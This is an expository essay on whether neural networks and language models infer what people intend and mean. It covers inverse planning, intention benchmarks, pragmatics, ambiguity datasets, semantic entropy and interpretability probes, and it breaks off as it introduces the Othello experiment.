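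A positive $\beta$ works less well for people who make the same mistake repeatedly. If a smoker wants to quit but lights a cigarette every morning, an observer who assumes that all mistakes are random will become more certain each day that she wants to go on smoking. To avoid this, the observer needs an assumption about habits or cravings. Some researchers have built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Asking the smoker would help too, but her answer is also behaviour, and it is informative only if people usually tell the truth about what they want.

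Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what it is reasonable to want and do. They point out that the limit also applies to people. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. The result therefore doesn't show that networks are worse than people at recognising intentions.

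The result also means that labels can help in a way the case against them overlooks. If people watch clips and label each with the purpose they infer, their shared assumptions affect the labels, and a network trained on those labels can learn the assumptions. It will also learn the labellers' errors. Cavallo and colleagues avoided those errors by telling the people handling the bottle what to do with it.

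### What networks learned from watching

Babies seem to have some of the necessary assumptions before their first birthday. In an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and they looked longer when the hand went left again, to the bear, than when it went right to the ball. They apparently understood the ball to be the goal of the reach, wherever it was. In another experiment, one-year-olds saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a bigger circle. They were surprised if the small circle still jumped once the obstacle was gone.

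*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like these into a test for machines. Its clips show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In each episode, eight clips establish how a shape behaves, and a ninth shows it doing something that either fits that behaviour or doesn't. The network predicts what comes next at every moment, and its largest error in the clip is used as the measure of its surprise. It passes if this error is larger for the ending that doesn't fit than for the one that does, so guessing would score 50%.

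Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on most of a set of 28,000 background episodes. In some episodes, a shape consistently chose one of two objects right beside it. In others, it travelled across the grid to a single object. The test combined these situations, so a network had to predict which of two distant objects the shape would choose. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next action, and one predicted the next frame of the video. Two of the three were recurrent, meaning they process a sequence in order and retain some memory of it.

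| What the network should expect | Actions, not recurrent | Actions, recurrent | Video, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape goes to the object it preferred before | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A different shape need not share that preference | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| The shape takes an efficient path (average) | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| The shape fetches a key only if a barrier is in its way (average) | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |

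The recurrent networks mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of its preferences. The other action network scored well below chance because it predicted that the shape would return to the same place, the mistake that Woodward's infants avoided.

The higher scores are weaker evidence of inferring intention than they look. When a shape had taken inefficient paths in the first eight clips, an observer had no reason to expect an efficient one in the ninth, but the recurrent networks predicted it anyway. In the task with the key, all three models scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but between 47% and 63% when a barrier blocked the object and the shape needed the key. Simply predicting that the shape will go straight to the object explains both results.

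These networks failed even though information about preferences was useful in their training. In the background episodes, they learned to use a shape's earlier choices to predict its next one, but they didn't do this when the objects were farther away. So training a network on a target that depends on a person's purpose can teach it to use clues to that purpose in familiar scenes but not in new ones.

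The comparison with infants is inexact. The infants watched hands, puppets and other displays that usually seemed more alive than a triangle on a grid, and each experiment tested only one ability. They also had months of experience with people, whereas the networks had only the background episodes. The results are stronger evidence against three small networks from 2021 than against deep learning in general.

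Inverse-planning models start with the assumptions that these networks failed to learn. Gandhi and colleagues note that such a model had been proposed for AGENT, a similar benchmark, but that it needs information about the scene that their benchmark doesn't provide. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a Bayesian model to their benchmark, representing agents and trials at separate levels. This structure makes it easy to represent that one shape likes the square while another may not. Because the designers built in this distinction between agents, the model's results can show how useful it is, but not whether a network could learn it.

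### Naming the purpose in everyday videos

Vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and answer in words, start with far more background knowledge than the networks of 2021. The paper that introduced IntentBench in 2024 found that they were good at identifying what people in a scene wanted, but poor at working out how the scene looked from another person's position. Seeing a scene from someone's position also matters for inferring their intentions, because people act on what they believe. For example, someone who can't see that a cup is empty may reach for it to drink.

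IntentQA, an earlier benchmark, uses videos of everyday life. In one, a man points at a screen to direct a child's attention. Each question is about what someone intended, how they went about it, or what happened before or after, and has five possible answers. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small vision-language model on the benchmark's training questions. The model answered 85.15% of the test questions correctly. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 57.64%, people scored 78.49%, and guessing would give 20%.

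This is strong evidence that a network trained on labelled examples can often pick out a purpose, but it doesn't show that the network understands purposes better than people do. An earlier system, "Blind GPT", scored 51.55%. If it saw only the text, as its name suggests, about half the questions can be answered without watching the video, by choosing whatever people usually intend. The trained model had also seen many questions from the same source, so it could learn what sort of answer the question writers tended to treat as correct, which would help it beat people who hadn't studied the benchmark.

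The models did much worse without the five options. When Rahimi and colleagues compared the models' own descriptions of an intention with the benchmark's answers, the word overlap was around 20% or less. They therefore proposed a two-stage method, in which one model suggests several possible goals and another selects the most plausible. This resembles the first and last steps of inverse planning, though neither model calculates what each goal would lead a person to do. The method achieved higher word overlap than models trained to answer directly. On the test questions, however, an ordinary model with no extra training scored slightly higher than the two-stage method on all four measures they used.

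These scores are hard to interpret because two good descriptions of the same intention, such as "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink", can have no words in common. The gap between the two kinds of test still matters, because a kitchen robot would have to work out what a person intends without being given five options that include the right one.

Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the people in the videos aren't deceiving anyone or pursuing goals they can't reach, which lets them treat a person's goal and intention as the same. Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs an assumption of this kind. This one is reasonable for a man making coffee but would fail for a pickpocket who bumps into someone on purpose.

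### Following an intention as the act unfolds

A model that identifies a person's purpose only after processing a whole video may be too slow to be useful. A robot designed to help has to infer that someone is thirsty before they finish drinking, and detect if they change their mind. To track what Searle calls an intention-in-action, an observer has to update its estimate as the person moves.

Fitch and Kvam (2026), in *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, tested how well people can infer a player's intention in a simple computer game. The experimenters told players to attack another ship, avoid it, or inspect it by staying close without touching it. Players then steered their own ship with a joystick for up to ten seconds. Other people watched recordings of the eight best players, cut off after one, four, seven or ten seconds, and guessed what each player was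 trying to do. Three groups of viewers, 281 people in all, averaged between 63.8% and 65.4% correct, compared with the one third expected from random guessing.

Fitch and Kvam trained several networks on recordings of other players. A network that received only the positions of the ships scored 66.7%. Summary statistics, such as how often the player approached the other ship, gave 68.3%. The best network scored 72.0% by combining those statistics with estimates from a psychological model of how people steer, such as the distance a player prefers to keep from the other ship. As in inverse planning, some built-in knowledge of how goals produce movement made the goal easier to infer.

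The networks could update their answer 60 times a second. Both the networks and the human viewers generally became more accurate as a game went on. After one second, viewers were much better at recognising that a player was avoiding the other ship, and the networks took about six seconds to catch up. The networks were better at recognising attacks. Across all three goals, accuracy over time did not differ substantially between viewers and networks, so the best network's higher average accuracy may partly reflect the different mixture of clip lengths on which it was tested.

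One failure resembles the shortcuts in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The network that received only positions recognised attackers very well at first, but did worse than chance on long games. A successful attacker ends the game quickly by hitting the other ship. The network apparently learned to treat long games as a sign of inspecting, so it misclassified attackers who kept missing. People also had trouble with these players, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the ship was to steer and thought the misses were deliberate.

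The players had the same goal throughout each game, so a network could score well without being able to detect a change of goal. Detecting a change is a separate ability, as the corridor example shows. Suppose the woman takes three steps towards A and then turns round. An observer who assumes that her goal never changes still gives A a probability of 98% after her first step back and 88% after her second. An observer who allows a 10% chance that she switches goals before each step gives A 51% and then 12%. Allowing for a switch makes little difference while she keeps going the same way. After her three steps towards A, the first observer gives A 99.8% and the second gives it 98.1%.

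## Do trained models reduce uncertainty about what a speaker means?

Words are usually better evidence of a purpose than movements are, but they can also leave a listener unsure. Suppose that in March a woman messages her friends that her wedding will be "next December". She may mean the coming December or the one after it. A friend who has to book a hotel pastes the message into a language model and asks which year she means.

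Uncertainty can take three forms here. The model might give a different reply if the friend asked again. It may divide its probability between the two years the bride could have meant. And the friend may still be uncertain after reading the reply.

Each of these can be high while the others are low. A model might give "this year" a probability of only 0.55 and still reply "this year" every time, if its operators have set it to produce only the most probable answer. If someone asks who won a village flower show in 1987, the model may have no uncertainty about what the question means but high uncertainty about the answer. A confident reply can also leave the friend sure of the wrong year. The critics' complaint is about meaning, so it concerns how uncertain the model and the friend are about what the bride meant, not how much the model's answers vary.

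The friend may become more certain of the wrong year, so a fall in her uncertainty doesn't show that a reply helped her. The loss formula from training, $L = -\log_2 p$, takes this into account if $p$ is the probability she gives to the year the bride meant. Suppose she starts with 0.5 for each year, and the reply moves her to 0.9 for whichever year it names. Her entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 whether or not the reply is right. Her loss falls from 1 bit to 0.15 if the reply is right, but rises to 3.32 if it is wrong. Over many such questions, replies she trusts this much reduce her average loss only if more than about 73% of them are right. If 60% are right, her average loss is 1.42 bits, so she would have done better to ignore the model. A reader who knew that only 60% were right would still gain an average of 0.03 bits of information per reply.

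### Working out what a speaker could have said

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the rational speech act account in 2012 to explain how a listener can learn more from an utterance than its literal meaning. The account applies inverse planning to language, so the listener infers which meaning would have led a cooperative speaker to choose those words.

If a teacher says "Some of the students passed", her statement is literally true even if all of them passed, but most listeners conclude that somebody failed. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) gives the usual explanation, which is that listeners expect the most informative true statement, and "all" would have been more informative. The rational speech act account turns this into a calculation. Suppose a listener starts by thinking it equally likely that all the students passed and that only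 some did.

1. A literal listener rules out only what the words exclude. After "some", both possibilities keep a probability of 0.5. After "all", the probability that everyone passed is 1.
2. The speaker chooses among true statements in proportion to the probability that each would lead the literal listener to give to the truth. If only some students passed, she has to say "some". If all of them passed, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so she says "some" one time in three.
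3. A listener who reasons about this speaker works backwards from what she said.

$P(\text{not all} \mid \text{"some"}) = \dfrac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$

The probability that everyone passed falls to 0.25, and the listener's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81. The reduction is small because this speaker is not very helpful. If she were 16 times as likely to say "all" as "some" when everyone had passed, the probability that everyone passed would fall to 0.06, and the uncertainty would fall to 0.31 bits.

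How the listener interprets "some" depends on what they assume about the speaker. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, she can't say "all" even if everyone has passed, so "some" leaves the listener at 0.5 for each possibility. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) describes the linguist Craige Roberts's view that the interpretation also depends on which question the speaker is answering. If someone has asked whether all the students passed, "some" suggests that not all did, but if the question was whether any of them passed, it need not. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) reports that people's ratings of how strongly "some" implies "not all" vary from sentence to sentence, and differences in the question people think is being answered may be part of the reason.

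In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) tested whether people reason about each other in this way. Two players looked at the same coloured shapes, each marked with a letter and a digit. One player could see only the letters and the other only the digits. They had to find the shape with a particular combination, such as B2, by sending messages of one or two words. In one game, the player with the letters says "square" and the player with the digits replies "circle". The first player can infer that a circle has the right digit. She can also infer that the square doesn't, because otherwise her partner would have clicked on it.

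Khani and colleagues collected 1,680 games from 168 pairs of players. They built a computer model in which every word has one simple literal meaning, so that "circle" means roughly "some circle fits what I can see". The model predicted the players' moves better when it included reasoning about the partner. This is good evidence that people do something like this reasoning, at least in a game with six shapes and a short list of useful words. In ordinary conversation, listeners aren't given a list of everything the speaker might have meant or might have said instead.

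A language model doesn't have these steps built in, but training on text can favour something with the same effect, at least if people who write that some students passed often go on to mention the ones who failed.

### Disagreement that a single label hides

Labels can remove the uncertainty that a listener has to deal with. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One such pair is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car." The right label is "neutral" if the speaker is worried about what may have happened, and "contradiction" if she is breaking bad news.

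This pair and the wedding in "next December" both come from AmbiEnt, a dataset that Liu, Wu and colleagues built to preserve such differences (*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, 2023). When they asked nine people to choose one label each for the sentences about the cat, seven chose "neutral" and two chose "contradiction". If a network's trainers keep only the majority label, the network gets the lowest loss by giving "neutral" a probability of 1, so training pushes it towards certainty about a sentence with two readings. If the trainers keep all nine labels, the network gets the lowest loss by giving "neutral" 7/9 and "contradiction" 2/9, which leaves 0.76 bits of uncertainty. That is closer to how people respond, but the proportions don't explain why people disagreed.

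AmbiEnt therefore gives each ambiguous example a set of labels, with a rewritten sentence for each reading. When the rewritten sentence began "I'm worried", all nine people chose "neutral", and when it began "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose "contradiction". Across the ambiguous examples that people labelled, a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once they saw the rewritten sentences (0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is complete agreement). So most of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the sentences, not from careless annotators. This won't be true of every task, because two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may understand it in the same way.

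A language model generated 1,503 of the 1,645 examples in AmbiEnt, and linguistics students then annotated them, so nobody meant anything by most of the dataset's sentences. AmbiEnt can therefore show whether a system recognises that a sentence has two readings, but not whether it would choose the one a real speaker had in mind.

### Noticing that a sentence is ambiguous

Liu and colleagues gave language models three tests with the ambiguous examples. In one, the model had to rewrite each example to express each of its readings and give the matching label. In another, it had to judge whether statements such as "This may mean…" and "This can only mean…" were true of a sentence and one of its readings.

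The remaining test used the probabilities a model assigns to text, so the model didn't have to describe the ambiguity. If a model allows for both readings of a sentence, text that would naturally follow either reading should be fairly probable after that sentence. Liu and colleagues generated 100 continuations of each rewritten sentence and measured how much less probable they became after the ambiguous original. They did the same with a sentence in which they had swapped one noun for another, such as "library" for "school". A model passed if the continuations of the true readings lost less probability than those of the altered sentence.

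| Test | Best model | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the sentence for each reading | GPT-4 | 32% | 90% for the dataset's own rewrites |
| Judge what a sentence may or must mean | GPT-4 | 63% | 50% for guessing |
| Expect what would follow either reading | FLAN-T5 | 81% | 33% for guessing |

GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings. It accepted that the sentence could mean either one, that it could mean only the first, and that it could mean only the second. FLAN-T5, a smaller model from Google, was the best at predicting both kinds of continuation, yet it produced no set of rewrites that people judged correct. A network's predictions can therefore allow for two readings that it is unable to list. The continuation test did not include GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give outsiders the probabilities they needed. The style of a continuation also affects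 how probable it is, so the 81% may partly reflect style as well as meaning.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest because much more capable models have replaced all the ones Liu and colleagues tested. But they show that in 2023, a model could write fluently and still be very bad at explaining why a sentence was unclear.

Liu and colleagues also tried using a network to warn readers about ambiguous political claims. One claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must spend in prison before they can apply for parole, which might mean that the required time is almost the shortest or almost the longest. They had a language model paraphrase 200 claims, and a smaller network flagged a claim if more than one label seemed to fit a paraphrase. It caught 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Only 12.4% of the claims it flagged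 were in that group, though Liu and colleagues found many real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

A reader who was sure that murderers in Rhode Island get out early would be both less certain and better informed after such a warning.

### Answers that agree with each other

One popular way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words and the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers before calculating the entropy. Two answers go in the same group if another language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. In the simplest version, the probability of a group is the share of the answers that fall into it.

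Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is

$H = -(0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 1.16$ bits.

If all ten answers are worded differently and each counts separately, the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. More than half of that apparent uncertainty is only about how to phrase the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They tested the method on trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic problems. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, semantic entropy would rank the right one as more reliable 79% of the time, compared with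 69% for entropy calculated from the wording and 50% for guessing. But the method depends on how the answers are grouped. When a model gave the date of an event sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, the answers went into separate groups and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Low semantic entropy means that a model's answers agree. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes such answers as more trustworthy, which is right on average. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, and a model can be consistently wrong about what someone is asking. Suppose a doctor asks for the maximum dose of a drug and forgets to mention that the patient is a child. If all ten answers give the correct adult dose, the semantic entropy is zero, even though the doctor meant to ask about the dose for a child.

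A high value is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the answer or the question may have more than one meaning. Rewriting the question can separate these causes. For example, a model asked ten times about a wedding "next December" might answer this year five times and next year five times, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If its answers all agree once the message specifies the year, all of that uncertainty came from the words "next December". But if someone asks who will do the catering and the model has no information about it, clearer wording won't help.

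### When a question is worth asking

*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) uses this idea to identify requests that a model should ask the user to clarify. It compares the model's average entropy for the original request with that for a version without the ambiguity. If the entropy falls by more than a chosen threshold, the method classifies the request as ambiguous for that model, whether or not people had labelled it ambiguous.

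This is a sensible way to find out when a model's own uncertainty comes from the wording. But a model that has settled on the wrong reading is not uncertain, so its entropy may hardly fall. The method could therefore miss some of the requests that most need a clarifying question.

The answer to a clarifying question should also help distinguish between the meanings. Answering "Do you mean December?" provides no information about the year of the wedding, whereas answering "This year or next year?" can provide a full bit. Even then, the question may not be worth asking. Suppose answering takes the user one minute, and booking a venue for the wrong year would take an hour to fix. An assistant should ask if the chance of a mistake is greater than one in sixty. If the user only wants a draft of an invitation, and correcting the year would take a minute, the assistant should go ahead even when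 the two years are equally likely, because corrections would take half a minute on average, less than the time needed to answer the question.

The uncertainty about the bride's meaning is the same in both cases, so counting how often a model asks questions is a poor measure of how well it understands people. A better test would record what each user wanted, let the model either ask or answer, and compare the time lost to its mistakes with the time spent on its questions.

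### Responding to intent instead of wording

People often express the same wish in different words. A traveller late for a flight might ask for the quickest route to Terminal B, or complain that Terminal B is far away and ask about shortcuts. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) argue in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a model which understands the traveller should respond the same way to both requests, and differently to a request with another purpose.

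They measure this by dividing up the variation in a model's answers. In an invented example, a model estimates a household's weekly grocery bill. Its average answer is \$400 for one household and \$600 for a larger one. Rephrasing the question moves the answer up or down by \$50, and repeating it word for word gives answers that vary randomly, with a variance of 7,500. The variance due to the household is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the variance due to the phrasing is $50^2 = 2{,}500$, so adding the random variance gives a total of 20,000. Half of the variation comes from what the user wanted to know, an eighth from the wording, and three eighths from chance.

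Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different details, such as a different income in a question about tax. They paraphrased the questions by translating them through a series of other languages and back into English, then discarded any paraphrases whose meaning had changed. They gave five models ten phrasings of each version, repeating each phrasing up to 25 times, and collected about 1.77 million answers.

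Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% in the three larger ones (12 billion to 70 billion). The 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest, so size was not the only factor. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The smaller ones seemed less sensitive only because so much of their variation was random. Questions about social planning were the most sensitive to wording.

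If two people want the same thing but get different answers because one of them writes less fluently, the model is drawing a false inference from the wording. The results show that this happened, but they are weaker evidence about understanding intentions, because Kunievsky and Evans define "intent" unusually, by the answers a user wants the model to give. By this definition, someone who asks for a random 1 or 0 to represent a coin toss has the same intent as someone who asks for one to represent the sign of a number.

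The experiment mostly varied intent by changing details in a question. A model that estimates a higher tax for a higher income has used the number the user typed, but it needn't have inferred whether the user is choosing between two jobs or checking a bill. Kunievsky and Evans also measure consistency, not correctness, so a model that systematically misunderstood every question could still score highly.

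The definition also assigns each prompt exactly one intent, so it excludes the wedding example, where the same words could express two intentions. A model could be perfectly consistent across paraphrases of "next December" and still fail to identify which year the bride meant.

### What text alone can settle

Even a perfect model couldn't extract information that the text doesn't contain. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines part of this problem mathematically, in response to Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. One reply to that claim is that text contains indirect evidence of meaning. For instance, programmers write tests asserting that two expressions have the same value, and most of these assertions are true.

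Merrill and colleagues give an imaginary learner more help than any real text would. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and an infallible source tells it whether the expressions have the same value in that context. It must use a finite number of these queries to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if someone can always tell from the representations whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

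They prove that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that has the same value as its target. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself. The learner uses the position of the string it finds as the representation, so two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

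They also prove that it can be impossible if the value of an expression depends on its context. Consider a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. In each language, programs can check whether a number $n$ is less than $M$. The learner can test as many values of $n$ as it likes, but it must eventually stop. Suppose $M$ is infinite, so every check comes out true, and the largest number the learner tries is 1,000. It would have received the same answers if $M$ had been 1,001. It therefore has to use the same representations for both languages, but the check on 1,001 is true in one and false in the other.

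This limit on what a learner can work out from such queries depends on demanding assumptions. The learner must be right in every context, choose among infinitely many languages and make no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues note that a learner dealing only with numbers up to some maximum can find $M$ efficiently. For a maximum of 1,000, about ten well-chosen queries are enough. Even the learner that stopped at 1,000 would be right about every number up to that point, so it would have removed a great deal of uncertainty, though not all of it.

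Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold for them. They add that the impossibility would remain even if the infallible source revealed speakers' intentions. The proof therefore doesn't depend on any special difficulty with intentions. It also doesn't show that text gives a learner no information about what people mean.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask a question closer to the critics' complaint, namely how much uncertainty about a speaker's meaning remains for someone who has only the utterance. If $M$ is now the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, then

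$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for a listener who knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. Suppose "There is something in the boot" is equally likely to come from a British or a Canadian writer, and that British writers mean a car boot 95% of the time and Canadians mean footwear 95% of the time. The words alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing where the writer comes from removes 0.71 bits and leaves 0.29.

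Cheng and Cotterell prove that the uncertainty left by the words limits how often any system can recover the meaning from them, however much training data it has. They tested the result on about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, where the task was to identify the intended pronoun. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun, so a question that is literally "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell estimated that the maximum possible accuracy was about 94%. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. Networks that used the internal activations of six language and vision-language models did little better.

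No model can exceed a correct ceiling, so it is no surprise that these stayed below it. They also barely improved on the simple rule, which is more interesting because it suggests that a single line of dialogue contains little information about a missing pronoun. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell accept that stronger ones might come closer to the ceiling.

The limit applies to people as much as to machines. A Mandarin speaker who saw one subtitle, without the film or the lines before it, would often have to guess. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot usually receives that as text. In the wedding example, the bride's earlier messages might mention that she has already sent invitations for this year. The ceiling is based on the assumption that such context is missing, but a model that receives those messages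 has some of it.

Their other main test used a game in which a speaker and a listener saw the same three coloured squares, and the speaker described one of them so that the listener could pick it out. The records include the colour the speaker had in mind, so they provide the independent evidence of intention that AmbiEnt lacks. Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 rounds in which the listener had chosen correctly. The estimated ceiling for recovering the colour from the words alone, to within a fixed margin, was 70%, and all six models fell below it. But "darkish red" is much easier to interpret for someone who can see that only one of the three squares is red. The comparison with the human listeners would be fairer if the models also saw the squares and were scored on how often they chose the right one.

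## Do networks represent what their inputs are about?

Because a network is opaque, critics can discount its good answers by arguing that it may be relying on something that only correlates with a person's purpose or a speaker's meaning.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that networks are too opaque for people to tell by inspection whether their parts correspond to anything in the world, but points out that this doesn't show the parts correspond to nothing. Similarly, a page in an undeciphered script could be a tax record or a scribe's practice strokes, and a tourist couldn't tell which by looking.

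Duede thinks the evidence in 2023 did not justify a general belief that a network's individual units and layers represent individual aspects of the world. In a simple formula that predicts people's weight from their height and age, nearly every term corresponds to something measurable. By contrast, physicists have modelled fluids on a grid of points whose connecting lines correspond to nothing in a real fluid, but the model reproduced the overall flow. Duede thinks networks are more like the fluid model. His claim is about networks in general, so it could still be true if some parts of some networks turned out to clearly represent something.

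### Why it matters how a network works

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that finding out whether a network is intelligent requires looking inside it. He criticises researchers at Microsoft who gave GPT-4 problems inspired by psychological tests and concluded from its answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, psychologists can credit her with intelligence partly because they know that her brain works much like an adult's. They have no such knowledge about a language model, which is built differently and was trained on a large part of the internet.

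Grzankowski's best-known example of a misleading performance is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with different questioners. They found that Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, because he was reading that person's unintended cues. Grzankowski admits that in this case observing more behaviour was enough to reveal how Hans did it.

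Given a sentence about John and Mary going to the shops that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues looked inside the model, tracing information through the network and intervening on its parts, and found that it picks out the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. A person might instead rely on knowing that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski calls the model's method a dumb process and says that it doesn't amount to linguistic competence.

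Testing the network on a sentence that also mentioned Mary twice would probably have exposed this shortcut without anyone looking inside the network. But an experimenter would have had to suspect the shortcut before writing that sentence, whereas looking inside can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

Grzankowski also thinks that what a network represents can matter morally. Suppose two networks both refuse mortgages to every Hispanic American applicant. One responds to a financially irrelevant property that all and only the Hispanic American applicants happen to have, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to refuse them. A bank should shut down both, but in his view only the second implements racism, and the bank could not tell from the decisions alone which network that was.

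### Three tests for a representation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out three tests that they paraphrase from Harding's work on language models. Applied to a network that watches people pick up cups, the tests imply that a pattern of activations represents the intention to drink if:

- the pattern carries information about that intention, so a probe can read it
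- the network uses this information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task
- the pattern can be wrong, so changing it can make the network mistake someone who is clearing the table for someone who wants a drink.

Researchers test for information with a probe:

1. They record each person's purpose independently, for example by telling people what to do with the cup.
2. They run the trained network on the clips and save the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, $h$.
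3. They train the probe on some of these lists, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. A simple linear probe gives the probability of drinking as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, where $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activations and training adjusts $w$ and $b$.
4. They measure how often the probe is right about clips that played no part in its training.

A good score proves little by itself, because the network computes its activations from the clip and can't add information about the person that the clip lacks. If $X$ is the clip and $Z$ the purpose, then

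$I(h;Z) \leq I(X;Z).$

Even a network with random weights would pass on some of what was in the clip. A powerful enough probe could then work out the purpose from the grip by itself, in which case the probe would have learned about purposes and the network would not. One safeguard is to ask how much the activations add to what a probe can learn from a simpler baseline, which is the aim of *Conditional probing* (2021). But the network might still ignore the information that the probe finds, so researchers also need an intervention:

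1. They run the network on a clip of someone clearing the table and save its activations and its output.
2. They change the activations until the probe reads "drink", for example by adding a multiple of the probe's weights: $h' = h + \alpha w$.
3. They put the changed activations back and let the later layers finish the calculation, with the clip unchanged.
4. They check whether the network now predicts that the cup will go to the person's lips. They should also try an equally large change in a random direction, because any big disturbance might alter the output.

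If the output changes as predicted, the network uses the state. It has also made a mistake about the clip, so the same experiment is evidence that the state can be wrong.

Not everyone thinks the third test is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include it among its criteria, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. The dispute affects few experiments, because an intervention can often test for use and error together.

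### Mistakes and mixtures

Researchers can make a network go wrong by intervening on it, but it is harder to say when a network has gone wrong on its own. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, explains why this difficulty is a problem for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside.

In its example, one of a network's states is active when the picture shows a horse, and also when it shows a cow at night. As with the zebras and painted mules, correlation can't determine whether the state stands for horses and misrepresented the cow, or stands for "horse or cow at night" and represented the cow correctly.

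The dialogue gives the teleosemantic answer that the state stands for whatever training selected it to respond to. One reader objected that if training never included a cow at night, it did not select against responding to one. The state's history would then fit "horse or cow at night" as well as "horse".

The best reply to the dialogue is to look at what the network predicts would be seen if someone shone a torch on the animal. Suppose that 80% of the dark shapes that activate the state are horses and 20% are cows. If the network then gives "horse" a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.72 bits, the lowest possible without more light, and "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of the state. If it gives "horse" a probability of 0.99, its average loss rises to 1.34 bits, because it gives "cow" a probability of only 0.01 even when the animal is a cow. In that case, the state is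 better described as standing for a horse.

This reply works well for a network that predicts what will happen in a film, but less well for a language model. If a model continues an essay by someone who believes that the earth is flat, "the earth is flat" may predict the text accurately. Researchers looking for a mistake about the earth itself would need to find a state that the model also relies on elsewhere, such as when it answers questions about time zones.

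Another reader pointed out that the researchers' probe may be at fault. If a probe for cats responds to raccoons, the network's own cat detector may still be working correctly. Even if the detector is faulty, later layers may correct the error, so an error in one state doesn't necessarily mean the network as a whole is wrong.

### The Othello board

The best-known experiment on these questions uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board, which can change every turn.

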